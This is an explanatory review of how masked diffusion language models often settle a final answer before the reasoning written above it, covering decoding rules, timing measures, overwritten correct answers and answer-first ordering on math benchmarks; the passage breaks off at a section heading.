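# Early Answer Convergence in Masked Diffusion Language Models

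## How does a masked diffusion model write an answer, and what does "early" mean?

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right. Most chatbots instead run on autoregressive models, which write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, in order. In *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that masked diffusion models often predict the correct final answer while much of the reasoning that comes before it in the text is still blank. They called this pattern "early answer convergence".

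The order of writing matters because people usually take a worked solution for the route to the answer. With an autoregressive model that is at least possible, since the model writes all the working before the answer. A masked diffusion model can fix the answer first and fill in the working above it afterwards. *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model often wrote an incorrect answer and then a rationale to go with it. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer that has become permanent stays in view at every later step, so it can influence the reasoning that appears before it in the text. The order of writing alone does not show whether the reasoning played any part in producing the answer.

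### From blank canvas to text

Generation begins with a prompt and a canvas, which is a fixed number of output positions that all hold a mask token. At each denoising step, the network takes the prompt and the whole canvas as input and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary for each masked position. The most probable token is that position's top prediction. A remasking rule then selects which predictions to keep. The other positions turn back into masks, and the next step predicts them again with the newly kept tokens as context. The loop ends when no masks remain.

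*Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the LLaDA model, describes the loop using a time variable *t* that runs from 1 (everything masked) to 0 (nothing masked). A step from *t* to a smaller value *s* turns a fraction *s*/*t* of the predictions back into masks. With a canvas of 512 positions and 256 steps, the first step discards 255/256 of its 512 predictions and keeps two. Halfway through, 256 masks are left, and the step discards 127/128 of its predictions, again keeping two. Each step keeps the same number of tokens, which the user sets in advance by choosing the length of the canvas and the number of steps. Using fewer steps makes generation faster, but more tokens are then kept in each step, and they may not fit together because the network predicts each position separately.

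The training objective is a single formula:

$$\mathrm{Loss}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,H,\,t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in H} -\log p_\theta\big(x^i \mid x_{\setminus H}\big)\right]$$

$x$ is a training text of *L* tokens. The training procedure draws *t* at random between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability *t*. $H$ is the set of masked positions, and $x_{\setminus H}$ is the text with those positions masked. The network $p_\theta$ predicts the hidden tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts and random draws. The sum runs over $H$, and each hidden token adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token. Masking hides *tL* tokens on average, so dividing by *t* stops heavily masked texts from dominating the sum. This loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the text, so lowering it fits a proper generative model. To teach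 the model to follow instructions, Nie and colleagues used the same loss but masked only the response.

Because *t* covers the whole range, training includes texts with one gap and texts with almost nothing left. The network learns to predict any token from any subset of the others, on either side of it. One of those cases is an answer whose working is entirely hidden, which is why the answer position has a top prediction from the very first step, good or bad. Horvitz and colleagues put the same point in terms of orders. For any order $o$ in which the positions could open, the model defines a probability for the text,

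$$p_\theta(x \mid o) = \prod_{j} p_\theta(x^{o(j)} \mid x_{o(<j)}),$$

where $x_{o(<j)}$ stands for the tokens already open when position $o(j)$ gets its token. Some orders put the reasoning before the answer and some put it after. The training objective weights them all equally, so the choice falls to the decoder, the procedure that runs the loop.

### Which predictions the decoder keeps

*On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Svete and Sabharwal, 2025) divides each step between a predictor, which proposes tokens, and a planner, which picks the positions to unmask. In the original theory, the planner uses random remasking, which turns each prediction back into a mask with probability *s*/*t*, regardless of the network's confidence in it.

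Svete and Sabharwal proved that if the positions open in a uniformly random order and the network predicts perfectly for every pattern of masks, the model can solve only the limited class of problems that a transformer (the standard network design behind language models) can solve in one pass. A random order sometimes opens the answer first, so a network that predicts perfectly must be able to give the answer without any intermediate work. A planner that opens the easy positions first avoids this limit because it can leave the hard ones until the intermediate results are filled in.

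Low-confidence remasking is the usual attempt at such a planner. The decoder uses the probability of the top prediction at each masked position as a measure of confidence, then keeps the most confident predictions and remasks the rest. A common variant, described in *Targeted Remasking* (2026), keeps every prediction above a fixed confidence threshold, up to a maximum number per step.

The choice of remasking rule can greatly change a model's accuracy. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school arithmetic word problems, Nie and colleagues' base model scored 52.3% with random remasking and 64.7% with the low-confidence rule. The instruction-tuned version scored 72.0% with random remasking but only 12.9% with the low-confidence rule. Its fine-tuning data included short responses padded with end-of-text markers, so the low-confidence rule kept too many of those markers and left too little room for a solution.

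Nie and colleagues addressed this problem with block decoding, also called semi-autoregressive decoding. The decoder splits the canvas into consecutive blocks and finishes each one before starting the next, but it can fill the positions within a block in any order. With blocks of 32 positions, the instruction-tuned model reached 73.8%. Yeom and colleagues instead suppress the confidence of the end markers, which lets them leave the whole canvas open at once.

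Block length limits how early an answer can become permanent, because nothing in a later block can become permanent until the earlier blocks are full. In their main benchmark runs on a 256-position canvas, Nie and colleagues used blocks of eight for GSM8K and one block of 256 for competition mathematics. Blocks of eight make the writing order nearly left to right, while a single block imposes no order. A figure for how early the answer comes is therefore hard to interpret without the block length.

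In all these standard decoders, a kept token never changes. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) calls such a token "locked-in" and treats this as a defect to repair, because the decoder cannot correct an early mistake. Some newer decoders reopen filled positions, but this can have little effect on the text. In one configuration that *Remask, Don't Replace* (2026) tested on GSM8K, only 1.2% of the reopened positions ended up with a different token.

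### A ten-position example

Suppose the prompt is "Ana has 8 pens and buys 5 more. How many pens does she have?" and the canvas has ten positions. The decoder uses low-confidence remasking and keeps one token per step, so it needs ten steps. The finished text is "8 + 5 = 13 pens, answer: 13", with the rationale in positions 1 to 7 and the answer in position 10. The run below is invented. Each row shows the top predictions at the positions still masked when the step begins, and the last column shows the position whose prediction the decoder keeps. Empty cells are positions filled earlier.

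| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Position kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | has | 8 | pens | 8 | pens | , | answer | : | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | Ana | has | 5 | = | 8 | pens | , | answer | | 13 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | − | 5 | = | 3 | pens | , | | | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | + | 8 | = | 15 | pens | | | | 13 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | + | 5 | = | 15 | | | | | 13 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | + | 5 | = | 13 | | | | | | 4 |
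| 7 | 8 | + | 5 | | 13 | | | | | | 1 |
| 8 | | + | 5 | | 13 | | | | | | 2 |
| 9 | | | 5 | | 13 | | | | | | 3 |
| 10 | | | | | 13 | | | | | | 5 |

The decoder first fills in the easy punctuation and stock words. At step 5, its most confident remaining prediction is the 13 at position 10, so it makes the answer permanent while the sum that should lead to it is still blank. The top prediction for the total in the working, at position 5, changes from 15 to 13 only after that.

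Whether the answer came "early" depends on which of three defensible definitions we use. First appearance is the step at which the top prediction at position 10 first matches the correct answer, 13, which happens at step 2. The prediction changes to 3 (8 minus 5) at step 3, then returns to 13 at step 4 and stays there, so stabilisation comes at step 4. Commitment, the step at which a token becomes visible and is never masked again, comes at step 5.

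Yeom and colleagues call a response "answer-first" when its answer commits before the median token of the rationale that precedes it in the text, and they call rationale written after the answer "backfill". The seven rationale tokens here commit at steps 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The answer commits before their median of 7, so this run is answer-first, and five of the seven tokens (71%) are backfill.

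A different decoder would separate the three moments. With two blocks of five positions, the decoder could not commit the answer before step 6, but the answer could still first appear at step 2, because the network also predicts the masked positions in later blocks. Random remasking might leave position 10 masked until the last step, long after its top prediction had settled. It might instead keep the token predicted for position 10 at step 3, and the response would then permanently end in a 3.

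Published claims that a model "knows" its answer early refer to different moments among these three. Li and colleagues measured first appearance, and only in runs whose final output contained the correct answer. This is the loosest of the three measures, since a later step may undo the match. *Time Is a Feature* (2025) found that models answered many questions correctly at some intermediate step but wrongly at the end, a pattern it calls "temporal oscillation". Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, tracked the stability of predictions separately from the model's certainty. A settled prediction can still be wrong, and Lu found that even late in the run, uncertainty helped predict whether the final answer would be correct. Yeom and colleagues recorded commitment.

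The three also differ in who can observe them, and when. Detecting a first appearance requires the correct answer, which an experimenter has but a decoder in ordinary use does not. Stabilisation can be confirmed only after the remaining steps have run without changing the answer. Commitment can be observed as it happens in any decoder that never changes a position once it is filled. A method that stops generation early must therefore predict stabilisation from the signals available at that step.

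### The models and the tests

Most of the evidence comes from three openly available models. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, from scratch as a masked diffusion model on 2.3 trillion tokens. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA 1.5*, produced LLaDA-1.5 by training the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B further on 350,000 pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Because one model is derived from the other, agreement between them counts for less than agreement between unrelated models would. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Dream 7B*, started Dream-7B from the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model, and retrained it on 580 billion tokens with a weighted form of the masked-token loss. Dream-7B still uses the internal state at one position to predict the token at the next, as autoregressive models do. If Dream writes more left to right than LLaDA,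 its autoregressive origin is an obvious possible cause, though the models differ in other ways too.

Besides GSM8K, the tests that recur are MATH-500 and MMLU. MATH-500 has 500 competition mathematics problems, with longer solutions than GSM8K's. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many school and professional subjects, so each answer can be a single letter.

These models are small by the standards of late 2026. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLaDA2.0*, scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) presents iLLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch that beats both LLaDA and Dream on average. Google released DiffusionGemma, which it adapted from the autoregressive Gemma 4, in June 2026. According to Thakoor (2026), in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model has 25.2 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active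 at a time. It refines blocks of 256 tokens in parallel and produces about 1,500 tokens per second on a single H100 chip. The largest commercial effort is Mercury 3, which the company Inception launched in October 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury, runs at 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms the fast autoregressive models GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5.

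Findings from LLaDA and Dream may not carry over to these systems, which may not be masked diffusion models. Thakoor describes DiffusionGemma's method as discrete diffusion, which includes both masked models and models trained to repair random wrong tokens. Inception describes Mercury 3 only as "diffusion-based". If a decoder can rewrite any token at any step, commitment in the sense used here might not happen until the end.

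## How early does the correct answer appear, and what do the percentages measure?

Li and colleagues reported that LLaDA-8B gets up to 97% of GSM8K questions and 99% of MMLU questions right with only half of the denoising steps. In the timing study that produced the GSM8K figure, only 24% of the correct answers had appeared by the halfway point when the decoder used low-confidence remasking and short blocks.

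### The timing study

Li and colleagues timed the first appearance of the correct answer in LLaDA-8B's top predictions, as a percentage of the full run, and counted only responses that ended up correct. On GSM8K, with a canvas of 256 positions, they found the following:

| Remasking rule | Block length | Suffix "Answer:" | Appeared by 25% of steps | Appeared by 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
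| Low-confidence | 32 | no | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Low-confidence | 32 | yes | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random | 256 | no | 88.5% | 97.2% |

The suffix is fixed text near the end of the canvas, followed by masked positions for the answer, so the answer's location is set before generation starts. Adding it to random remasking raised the share of correct answers that had appeared by a quarter of the steps from 88.5% to 94.6%. For one model on one test, this share ranged from 8% to 95%, depending on the setup.

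Li and colleagues tested both remasking rules on MMLU with a canvas of 128 positions and a single block. They report the best case in the text, 99% by half of the steps, and show the other results in histograms.

In one GSM8K problem under low-confidence remasking, the correct answer became the top prediction at step 119 without the suffix and at step 88 with it. If that run had 256 steps, as in the paper's main GSM8K configuration, those are 46% and 34% of the way through. Most reasoning tokens changed several times before the decoder kept them, while the answer tokens changed less and settled earlier.

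In another example, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber, and the question asks for the total. About halfway through decoding, the response already ended in "The answer is 3", and the sentences restating the problem were mostly in place, but the key calculation, 2 / 2 = 1, was still masked.

The study first appeared in August 2025 and later at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The conference version, *Diffusion Language Model Knows the Answer Before It Decodes* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), kept the 97% and 99% figures. Its abstract now describes the benefit as applying to tasks "with identifiable answer regions", which excludes most open-ended writing.

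### A share of which responses?

Some notation makes the measure precise. Let $K$ be the last step, let $c_k$ be 1 if the top predictions at step $k$ give the correct answer and 0 if they do not, and let $F$ be the first step with $c_k = 1$. The halfway figures are estimates of

$$P(F \le K/2 \mid c_K = 1),$$

the probability that the correct answer had appeared by halfway, given that the response ended up correct.

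The percentages are shares of the model's correct responses, not of all questions. In Li and colleagues' benchmark runs, LLaDA-8B scored 77.1% on GSM8K and 54.1% on MMLU with all of its steps, so it cannot have answered 99% of all MMLU questions correctly with half the steps. If those scores also held in the timing study, the 99% on MMLU would be about 54% of all questions, and the 24.2% on GSM8K would be about 19%.

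The condition also removes every run in which the correct answer appeared and then vanished. Even in the remaining runs, a first appearance may not last, as in the example of Ana's pens. The caption to Li and colleagues' histograms says that correct answer tokens "stabilize" well before the end, but a count of first matches cannot establish that. Because an answer cannot settle before it appears, the count shows only that the share of answers settled by halfway is at most the share that had appeared by then.

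On multiple-choice questions, chance also raises the count. If the top prediction at the answer position were an independent random guess among four letters at each step, the probability of it being right at least once in $n$ steps would be $1 - (3/4)^n$, which is 76% after five steps and 99% after sixteen. Real predictions at neighbouring steps are far from independent, so the effect of chance is smaller than this. Still, if the prediction takes two different letters at random, there is a 50% chance that one of them is right. A useful control would be to count how often a particular wrong letter appears by the same step.

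Still, answers sometimes settle very early by a stricter measure. *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (Kim and Choi, 2026) recorded when the predicted answer letter stabilised in LaViDa, a masked diffusion model that takes images as well as text, on three sets of visual questions. In single-block runs of 64 steps, numbered from zero, the prediction stabilised on average at steps 0.93, 1.92 and 6.41, and the letter became permanent at steps 7.60, 12.14 and 23.65. This measure is stricter because a prediction that briefly lands on the correct letter and then changes does not count as stable. But the prediction cannot change once the letter is permanent, so on the first set it had to hold for only about seven steps.

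### Steps are not the same as reasoning

On a fixed canvas, half of the decoding steps can be quite different from half of the reasoning. Suppose a short solution has its answer at position 100 of 256, followed by end-of-text markers. With blocks of 32 and one token per step, the decoder finishes the fourth block, positions 97 to 128, at step 128. The answer has then appeared by the halfway point even if the decoder generated all of the working first, and the remaining steps only fill in padding.

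Kim and Choi avoid this problem by measuring how much of the canvas before the answer is still blank when the answer settles. In their single-block LaViDa runs, the average was between 89.4% and 98.1%. This measure shows when the answer settles relative to the text before it, but it also counts formatting and any filler in that region, so it doesn't measure only unwritten reasoning.

### Two changes at once

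Between the GSM8K results of 24.2% and 97.2%, Li and colleagues changed both the remasking rule and the block length (from 32 to 256), so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from each.

Kim and Choi's results suggest that block length could explain much of the difference in how early the answer appears. On their visual-search test, they cut the block length from 128 to 8 and kept the model, canvas and number of steps fixed. The answer then settled at step 53.82 instead of 6.41, and the share of the canvas before the answer that was still blank fell from 89.4% to 1.7%. Part of that shift comes from how they recorded the answer, since they could observe its position only once its block was active. Li and colleagues tracked every position throughout, so block length would probably affect their figures less.

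Running low-confidence remasking on a single block of length 256 could separate the causes, but this is awkward because the instruction-tuned LLaDA tends to fill its output with end markers when the output isn't divided into blocks. MMLU gives a cleaner comparison because both rules used the same block length there.

Random remasking also raises the 97.2% figure. With one block and one token per step, the decoder fills a given position at a random moment, so half of all single-token answers become permanent by the halfway point. In a run that ends correctly, such an answer must have been correct when the decoder kept it, so it counts as having appeared by then. Up to half of the correct runs would therefore count as having the answer by halfway even if the model's predictions never matched it before the decoder kept it. The true floor is somewhat below half, because answers kept late, with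 more context in view, are more likely to be correct and so make up more of the correct runs. At the quarter mark the floor is at most 25%, and the observed figure is 88.5%, so most of the early matches reflect what the model predicted.

Random remasking is also less accurate than low-confidence remasking, although the gap was only 1.8 points in Nie and colleagues' tests of the instruction-tuned model with blocks of 32. A less accurate decoder probably fails on the harder questions first, and the study drops wrong responses, so the questions left for random remasking are probably easier. The two percentages therefore describe different sets of questions, and the selection favours random remasking. The size of this effect depends on how many questions are dropped, and with an accuracy gap of two points it would be small.

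### Correct answers that disappear

*Time Is a Feature*, also from August 2025, covers the runs that Li and colleagues left out. It compares two scores for the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5. The final pass rate is ordinary accuracy at the last step, $P(c_K = 1)$. The ever-pass rate is the share of questions the model answers correctly at one or more steps, $P(F \le K)$. All runs used block decoding with low-confidence remasking.

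On GSM8K with a canvas of 128 tokens, LLaDA-8B had the correct answer at some step for 80.5% of questions, but at the final step for only 68.5%. On one math problem, the model had the correct answer, 25, at step 55 of 64 but finished with 2.

Dividing the gap by the ever-pass rate gives the share of correct answers that later steps overwrote for good:

| Test | Canvas | Correct at the end | Correct at some step | Share lost |
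|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 | 68.5% | 80.5% | 15% |
| GSM8K | 256 | 76.3% | 85.2% | 10% |
| GSM8K | 512 | 78.2% | 80.3% | 3% |
| MATH-500 | 128 | 27.4% | 40.2% | 32% |
| MATH-500 | 256 | 33.4% | 45.6% | 27% |
| MATH-500 | 512 | 35.8% | 47.2% | 24% |

On grade-school problems with a long canvas, almost every correct answer that appears remains in the final output. On competition problems, about a quarter or more are later overwritten, even on the longest canvas. A method that stops at the first plausible answer would sometimes benefit, because it could stop before a correct answer is overwritten.

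The ever-pass rate counts a question as correct if the answer matches at any one of dozens of steps, so it doesn't show that the model knew these answers and forgot them. The correct number can appear at the answer position because it occurs in the question, or because incorrect working produces it temporarily.

Accuracy does not rise steadily during a run. On SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, about 39% of answers were correct at the first step, when the canvas was still blank. Accuracy then fell noticeably between steps 3 and 20 before it recovered. On MATH-500, about 4% of answers were correct at the first step.

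### Temporal semantic entropy

*Time Is a Feature* also introduces a measure of how much an answer moves around during a run, which needs no knowledge of the correct answer. It takes the answer predicted at each step and groups together answers with the same meaning, so that "18" and "18.00" count as one. If $P_j$ is the total probability weight of the answers in group $j$, the temporal semantic entropy is

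$$\mathrm{TSE} = -\sum_j P_j \log P_j.$$

A run that predicts the same answer at every step has an entropy of 0. If all $K$ steps have equal weight and each gives a different answer, the entropy is $\log K$.

Consider an invented run of eight steps that predicts 12, 12, 18, 18, 18.00, 18, 20, 20. With equal weight for each step, the three groups have shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The entropy is

$$-(0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.25 \ln 0.25) \approx 1.04,$$

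exactly half of the maximum, $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$. If the correct answer is 18, this is also a case of overwriting. A run that predicted 20 at all eight steps would have an entropy of 0 and be just as wrong.

On all four tests in *Time Is a Feature*, questions the model finally got right had lower average entropy than those it got wrong. Rewarding the model for low entropy during training, without giving it the correct answers, raised accuracy by an average of 24.7 points on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and by 0.1 to 2.0 points on GSM8K. The training procedure used only answers from the second half of each run, because those from the first half tended to be rough and less reliable. This is some evidence against a general claim that half of the steps are enough.

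It is less clear how well a steady answer indicates a correct one. Li and colleagues found that wrong GSM8K answers usually changed for the last time in the final 20% of steps. They concluded that the model is typically uncertain when it is wrong, and they treat this as a natural safeguard for Prophet, their early-exit decoder. But they compared the *last change* of wrong answers with the *first appearance* of correct ones. A last change tends to come later than a first appearance whether or not the answer is correct, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between wrong and correct answers.

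Kim and Choi measured how much of the canvas before the answer was still blank when the answer settled, and found hardly any difference between correct and wrong answers. On one test, the figures were 98.5% for correct answers and 97.1% for wrong ones. On another, they were 96.8% and 95.1%. Both tests used multiple-choice questions about images, where a model can settle on a wrong answer quickly and keep it, so wrong answers in arithmetic may well behave differently.

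Amador Díaz López (2026), in *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models*, studied how steady the output was across 32,000 runs of LLaDA and Dream models, 20 per question. When the output settled early within a run, the 20 runs tended to agree on the final answer. This held on three of the four tests, but the link was not statistically significant on GSM8K. All 20 runs could still agree on a wrong answer, so early settling seems to be better evidence that the model would give the same answer again than that the answer is right.

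### Voting across steps

If correct answers sometimes disappear late in a run, a vote over the answers from every step might recover them. *Time Is a Feature* tests three ways of weighting that vote. If $u$ is the fraction of the run completed, a step's answer counts 1 under equal weighting, about $u$ under linear, and about $e^{5u}$ under exponential. The vote needs no extra passes of the model because the decoder already computes the intermediate answers.

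In the invented run above, 18 wins the equal vote by four steps to two and the linear vote by 2.25 to 1.88, but 20 wins the exponential vote by about 228 to 84. Exponential weighting favors late steps so strongly that an answer that holds the last nine of 64 steps wins outright.

It was still the best of the three on average. For LLaDA-8B, it raised accuracy by an average of 1.5 points across four tests and three canvas lengths. On GSM8K with a canvas of 128, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 70.1%, closing 1.6 points of the 12-point gap between the final and ever-pass rates. The largest gain was on Countdown, from 20.3% to 25.0%. Equal weighting lowered accuracy in eight of the twelve combinations of test and canvas length, by as much as 5.1 points.

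Equal votes would do less harm if early predictions were generally as good as late ones. Early predictions contain correct answers but also many wrong ones, and a decoder has trouble telling them apart without the answer key. On Sudoku, where fewer than 5% of intermediate answers were correct, exponential voting cut accuracy on the longest canvas from 5.5% to 2.8%.

Some later methods vote over answers from newly generated text instead of answers from earlier steps, which takes more computation. *Prefix-Denoising Consistency* (2026) keeps the first 10%, 50% or 90% of a finished response, has the model regenerate the rest, and takes a majority vote over the new answers. *dVoting* (2026) votes over repeated samples and regenerates only the positions where earlier samples disagree.

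### Which claim each number supports

In 97.2% of the GSM8K runs that LLaDA-8B ends up getting right with random remasking and a single block, the correct answer has been its top prediction at least once by the halfway point. Showing that half of the steps are enough would require stopping every run there and scoring all of them, including those that would have ended wrong. The 99% on MMLU has the same limits, and some of those early predictions may have matched the correct letter by chance.

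With low-confidence remasking, blocks of 32 and no suffix, only 24.2% of the correct answers had appeared even once by halfway. This is the more informative figure because first appearance is such a loose measure. The remaining three quarters or so had not appeared at all, so they cannot have settled by then. Adding the suffix raises the figure to 75.8%, which is the cleanest comparison in the GSM8K study because the remasking rule and block length stay the same. It shows that marking a place for the answer makes the first match appear earlier, but not that the match lasts.

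The gap between 80.5% and 68.5% shows that later steps overwrite some correct answers. Choosing the step perfectly could add at most those 12 points to accuracy in that setting, and it would require already knowing the answer.

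## What decides whether the answer or the reasoning settles first?

With low-confidence remasking, the decoder fills in the tokens the model is most confident about, so it fixes easy answers earlier than hard ones, wherever they appear in the text. But confidence also depends on other factors, such as whether neighbouring positions are already filled, and the model can be very confident in a wrong token. Researchers have changed the order in which the answer and reasoning settle by varying question difficulty, the prompt, canvas length and decoder settings while keeping the model fixed. The evidence on training history is weaker because most of it comes from comparing LLaDA with Dream, which differ in many other ways.

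### Harder answers wait longer

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) built ReasonOrderQA, a test that let them control how hard the answer is to work out. Each of its 1,000 problems hides three or four numbers in a passage of about 1,000 tokens, in sentences such as "The secret key X is 42". The model has to find the numbers and put them into a formula, and the formula sets the difficulty level, from D1 to D4. In the reversed layout, the researchers prompt the model to print the answer first, then the reasoning, then the list of numbers it found.

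In one experiment, the instruction-tuned LLaDA-8B filled a single block of 256 positions, keeping one token per step, and the step at which the whole answer became visible was recorded. The same model was then forced to fill the block from left to right.

| Level | Formula | Answer visible, low-confidence remasking | Answer visible, left to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | step 10.1 | step 10.0 |
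| D2 | X + Y − Z | step 12.8 | step 10.1 |
| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | step 63.1 | step 11.9 |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | step 203.1 | step 13.4 |

The wait comes from the decoder's use of confidence, since the model and the problems are the same in both columns. In the left-to-right runs, the step number is the position of the last answer token. It rises by only 3.4 steps, because harder formulas give longer answers, compared with 193 steps under low-confidence remasking. The levels differ in more than the formula, though, since Yu and colleagues drew numbers from 1 to 20 for D1 and from 1 to 100 for D3 and D4.

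The model's average confidence in the answer tokens fell from about 0.99 at D1 to about 0.55 at D4. That average covers all the steps, so if it includes steps after the answer became visible, early commitment would itself raise the average.

The effect was much smaller on MATH-500. The answer became visible at step 49.3 for the easiest of the five levels and step 71.6 for the hardest, with little difference among the three hardest. Average confidence fell only slightly, from 0.59 to 0.56.

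Yu and colleagues' results only partly support their argument that the delay helps by giving the model time to settle the reasoning before the answer. At D4, where the delay was longest, the model solved one of 109 problems. At D3, correct answers became visible at around step 30 on average, well before the overall average of 63.1, so the wrong ones must have taken much longer. Within a level, a long delay seems to be more a sign that the model can't compute the answer than that it is working it out.

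The reasoning also may not have settled first. Yu and colleagues tracked the list of hidden numbers, which should be the easiest part of the response, and noted when the model's top predictions for it were almost entirely right. This took 87 steps at D1, 49 at D2, 63 at D3 and 20 at D4. The answer became permanent long before that point at D1 and D2, and at about the same time at D3. The answer clearly came last only at D4, where nearly all the answers were wrong. About 99% of the D1 answers were correct, so the model can evidently add three numbers from the passage without writing them down first.

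### When the answer has to come at the top

An autoregressive model that has to print its answer first must write it before any of the working. A masked diffusion model can leave the top of the canvas blank and come back to it. Yu and colleagues call the ability to keep accuracy under this reversal "order robustness", and they measured it on ReasonOrderQA for several decoding rules, with the autoregressive model Qwen2.5-7B for comparison:

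| Model and rule | Reasoning printed first | Answer printed first | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, widest gap between top two tokens | 74.7% | 60.0% | 14.7 |
| LLaDA, low-confidence remasking | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| LLaDA, lowest entropy | 60.4% | 54.5% | 5.9 |
| LLaDA, random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 |
| LLaDA, left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |

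On GSM8K, the reversal lowered accuracy by 2 points for LLaDA, 46 for Dream and 67 for Qwen. Dream also lost 11 points on MATH-500 and 16 on ReasonOrderQA. The paper sometimes calls these relative drops, but they fit its reported accuracies better as percentage points. LLaDA's accuracy on GSM8K was stable but low, at about 55% in either layout.

The order in which LLaDA commits tokens can explain only a small part of the gap between LLaDA and Qwen, although Yu and colleagues credit LLaDA's robustness to confidence-based ordering. When the answer comes first and LLaDA fills the canvas from left to right, it has to fix the answer before any reasoning is visible, just as Qwen does. It still lost only 16.8 points, against Qwen's 62.4. Random remasking, which ignores confidence, lost fewer points than low-confidence remasking. The confidence rule does give higher accuracy than left-to-right filling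 in both layouts, by 5 points when the reasoning comes first and by 10 when the answer does.

They identify two conditions under which the ordering stops helping. One is a lack of contrast in difficulty between the parts of the problem. At D2, accuracy levelled off at about 55% after about 20 steps, whereas at D3 it kept rising, from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end. They argue that finding the numbers and combining them are about equally hard at D2, so confidence cannot rank one above the other and the decoder commits to the answer too soon, while at D3 the multiplication is plainly harder than finding the numbers. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on two curves, and they did not vary the contrast separately from the formula.

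The other condition is a long canvas, and they did vary canvas length. With 64 positions, the top predictions contained the right list of numbers within 4 to 11 steps at every level. With 256 positions, this took 20 to 87 steps, and accuracy was lower and stopped improving earlier.

### Hard problems are answer-first more often

Yeom and colleagues studied ordinary responses, with the reasoning above the answer. They used low-confidence remasking on an open canvas of 512 positions and suppressed the end-of-text markers. On MATH-500, LLaDA-8B's median answer committed 23% of the way through the run, while the median reasoning token committed at 50%. By their measure, the answer settled first in 73.9% of the responses.

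The rate rose with difficulty, from 36.4% at the easiest MATH level to 92.2% at the hardest. On GSM8K, it rose from 4.5% for the problems with the shortest reference solutions to 41.1% for those with the longest. At first sight, this contradicts Yu and colleagues, who found that harder answers settle later.

The two findings can both be true because Yu and colleagues timed only the answer, while Yeom and colleagues compared its timing with that of the reasoning. Suppose that on an easy problem the answer commits at step 60 and the median reasoning token at step 50. On a hard problem with much more working, the answer might commit at step 80 and the median reasoning token at step 150. The answer commits later on the hard problem, but only the hard problem's response is answer-first.

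The timing data fit this account. On GSM8K, answers settled slightly later for harder problems (a correlation of 0.144), but the link disappeared once Yeom and colleagues controlled for when the reasoning settled. On MATH-500, they found no significant link between difficulty and when the answer settled. However, they did not vary difficulty experimentally, and problems at different MATH levels also differ in subject, answer form and solution length, any of which could affect the order.

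### Asking for reasoning makes the answer come earlier

On 1,069 GSM8K questions, Yeom and colleagues compared two prompts for LLaDA-8B. One was an instruction to finish with "The answer is X", and the other put "Let's think step by step" before that instruction. The questions, model and decoder were the same, so the added sentence caused the answer-first rate to rise from 15.9% to 24.5%.

It is unclear why adding the sentence has this effect. Longer reasoning would push the median reasoning token later, but in a pilot on 250 questions, the median response grew only from 277 to 284 tokens, and 96.4% of responses to the shorter prompt already contained reasoning. The effect on the order of writing is the opposite of what someone would want if they added the sentence to make the model reason before it answers.

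### A longer canvas can remove the backfill

Yeom and colleagues also ran MATH-500 on canvases of different lengths. The table gives the backfill, the share of reasoning positions that committed after the answer:

| Model | 256 positions | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 80% | 77% | 46% | 2% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 84% | 80% | not tested | 6% |
| Dream-7B | 2% | 2% | not tested | 1% |

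For LLaDA-8B, the reasoning that committed before the answer took up 19% of the shortest canvas and 31% of the longest, a rise from about 50 positions to about 320. Dream's share fell from 67% to 21%, but its number of positions rose slightly, from roughly 170 to 215. Dream therefore commits a similar amount of reasoning before its answer regardless of canvas length, while LLaDA commits far more when the canvas is longer.

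Runs varied more than the fall from 80% to 2% suggests. The share of LLaDA-8B runs with less than 10% backfill rose from 4.1% at 256 positions to 20.7%, 42.9% and finally 57.3% at 1,024, so even on the longest canvas more than four runs in ten had at least 10% backfill. Yeom and colleagues describe a mixture of two kinds of run. In one, the model fixes the answer early and keeps writing until the canvas is full, and in the other it stops with little left to write. The second kind becomes more common as the canvas gets longer.

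The questions were the same at every length, so canvas length does cause the difference within each LLaDA model, though it isn't clear how. A longer canvas isn't always better. Yu and colleagues found that going from 64 to 256 positions gave worse results, but they measured accuracy and retrieval, with the answer printed at the top. The only canvas length the two studies share is 256.

### Filled positions attract their neighbours

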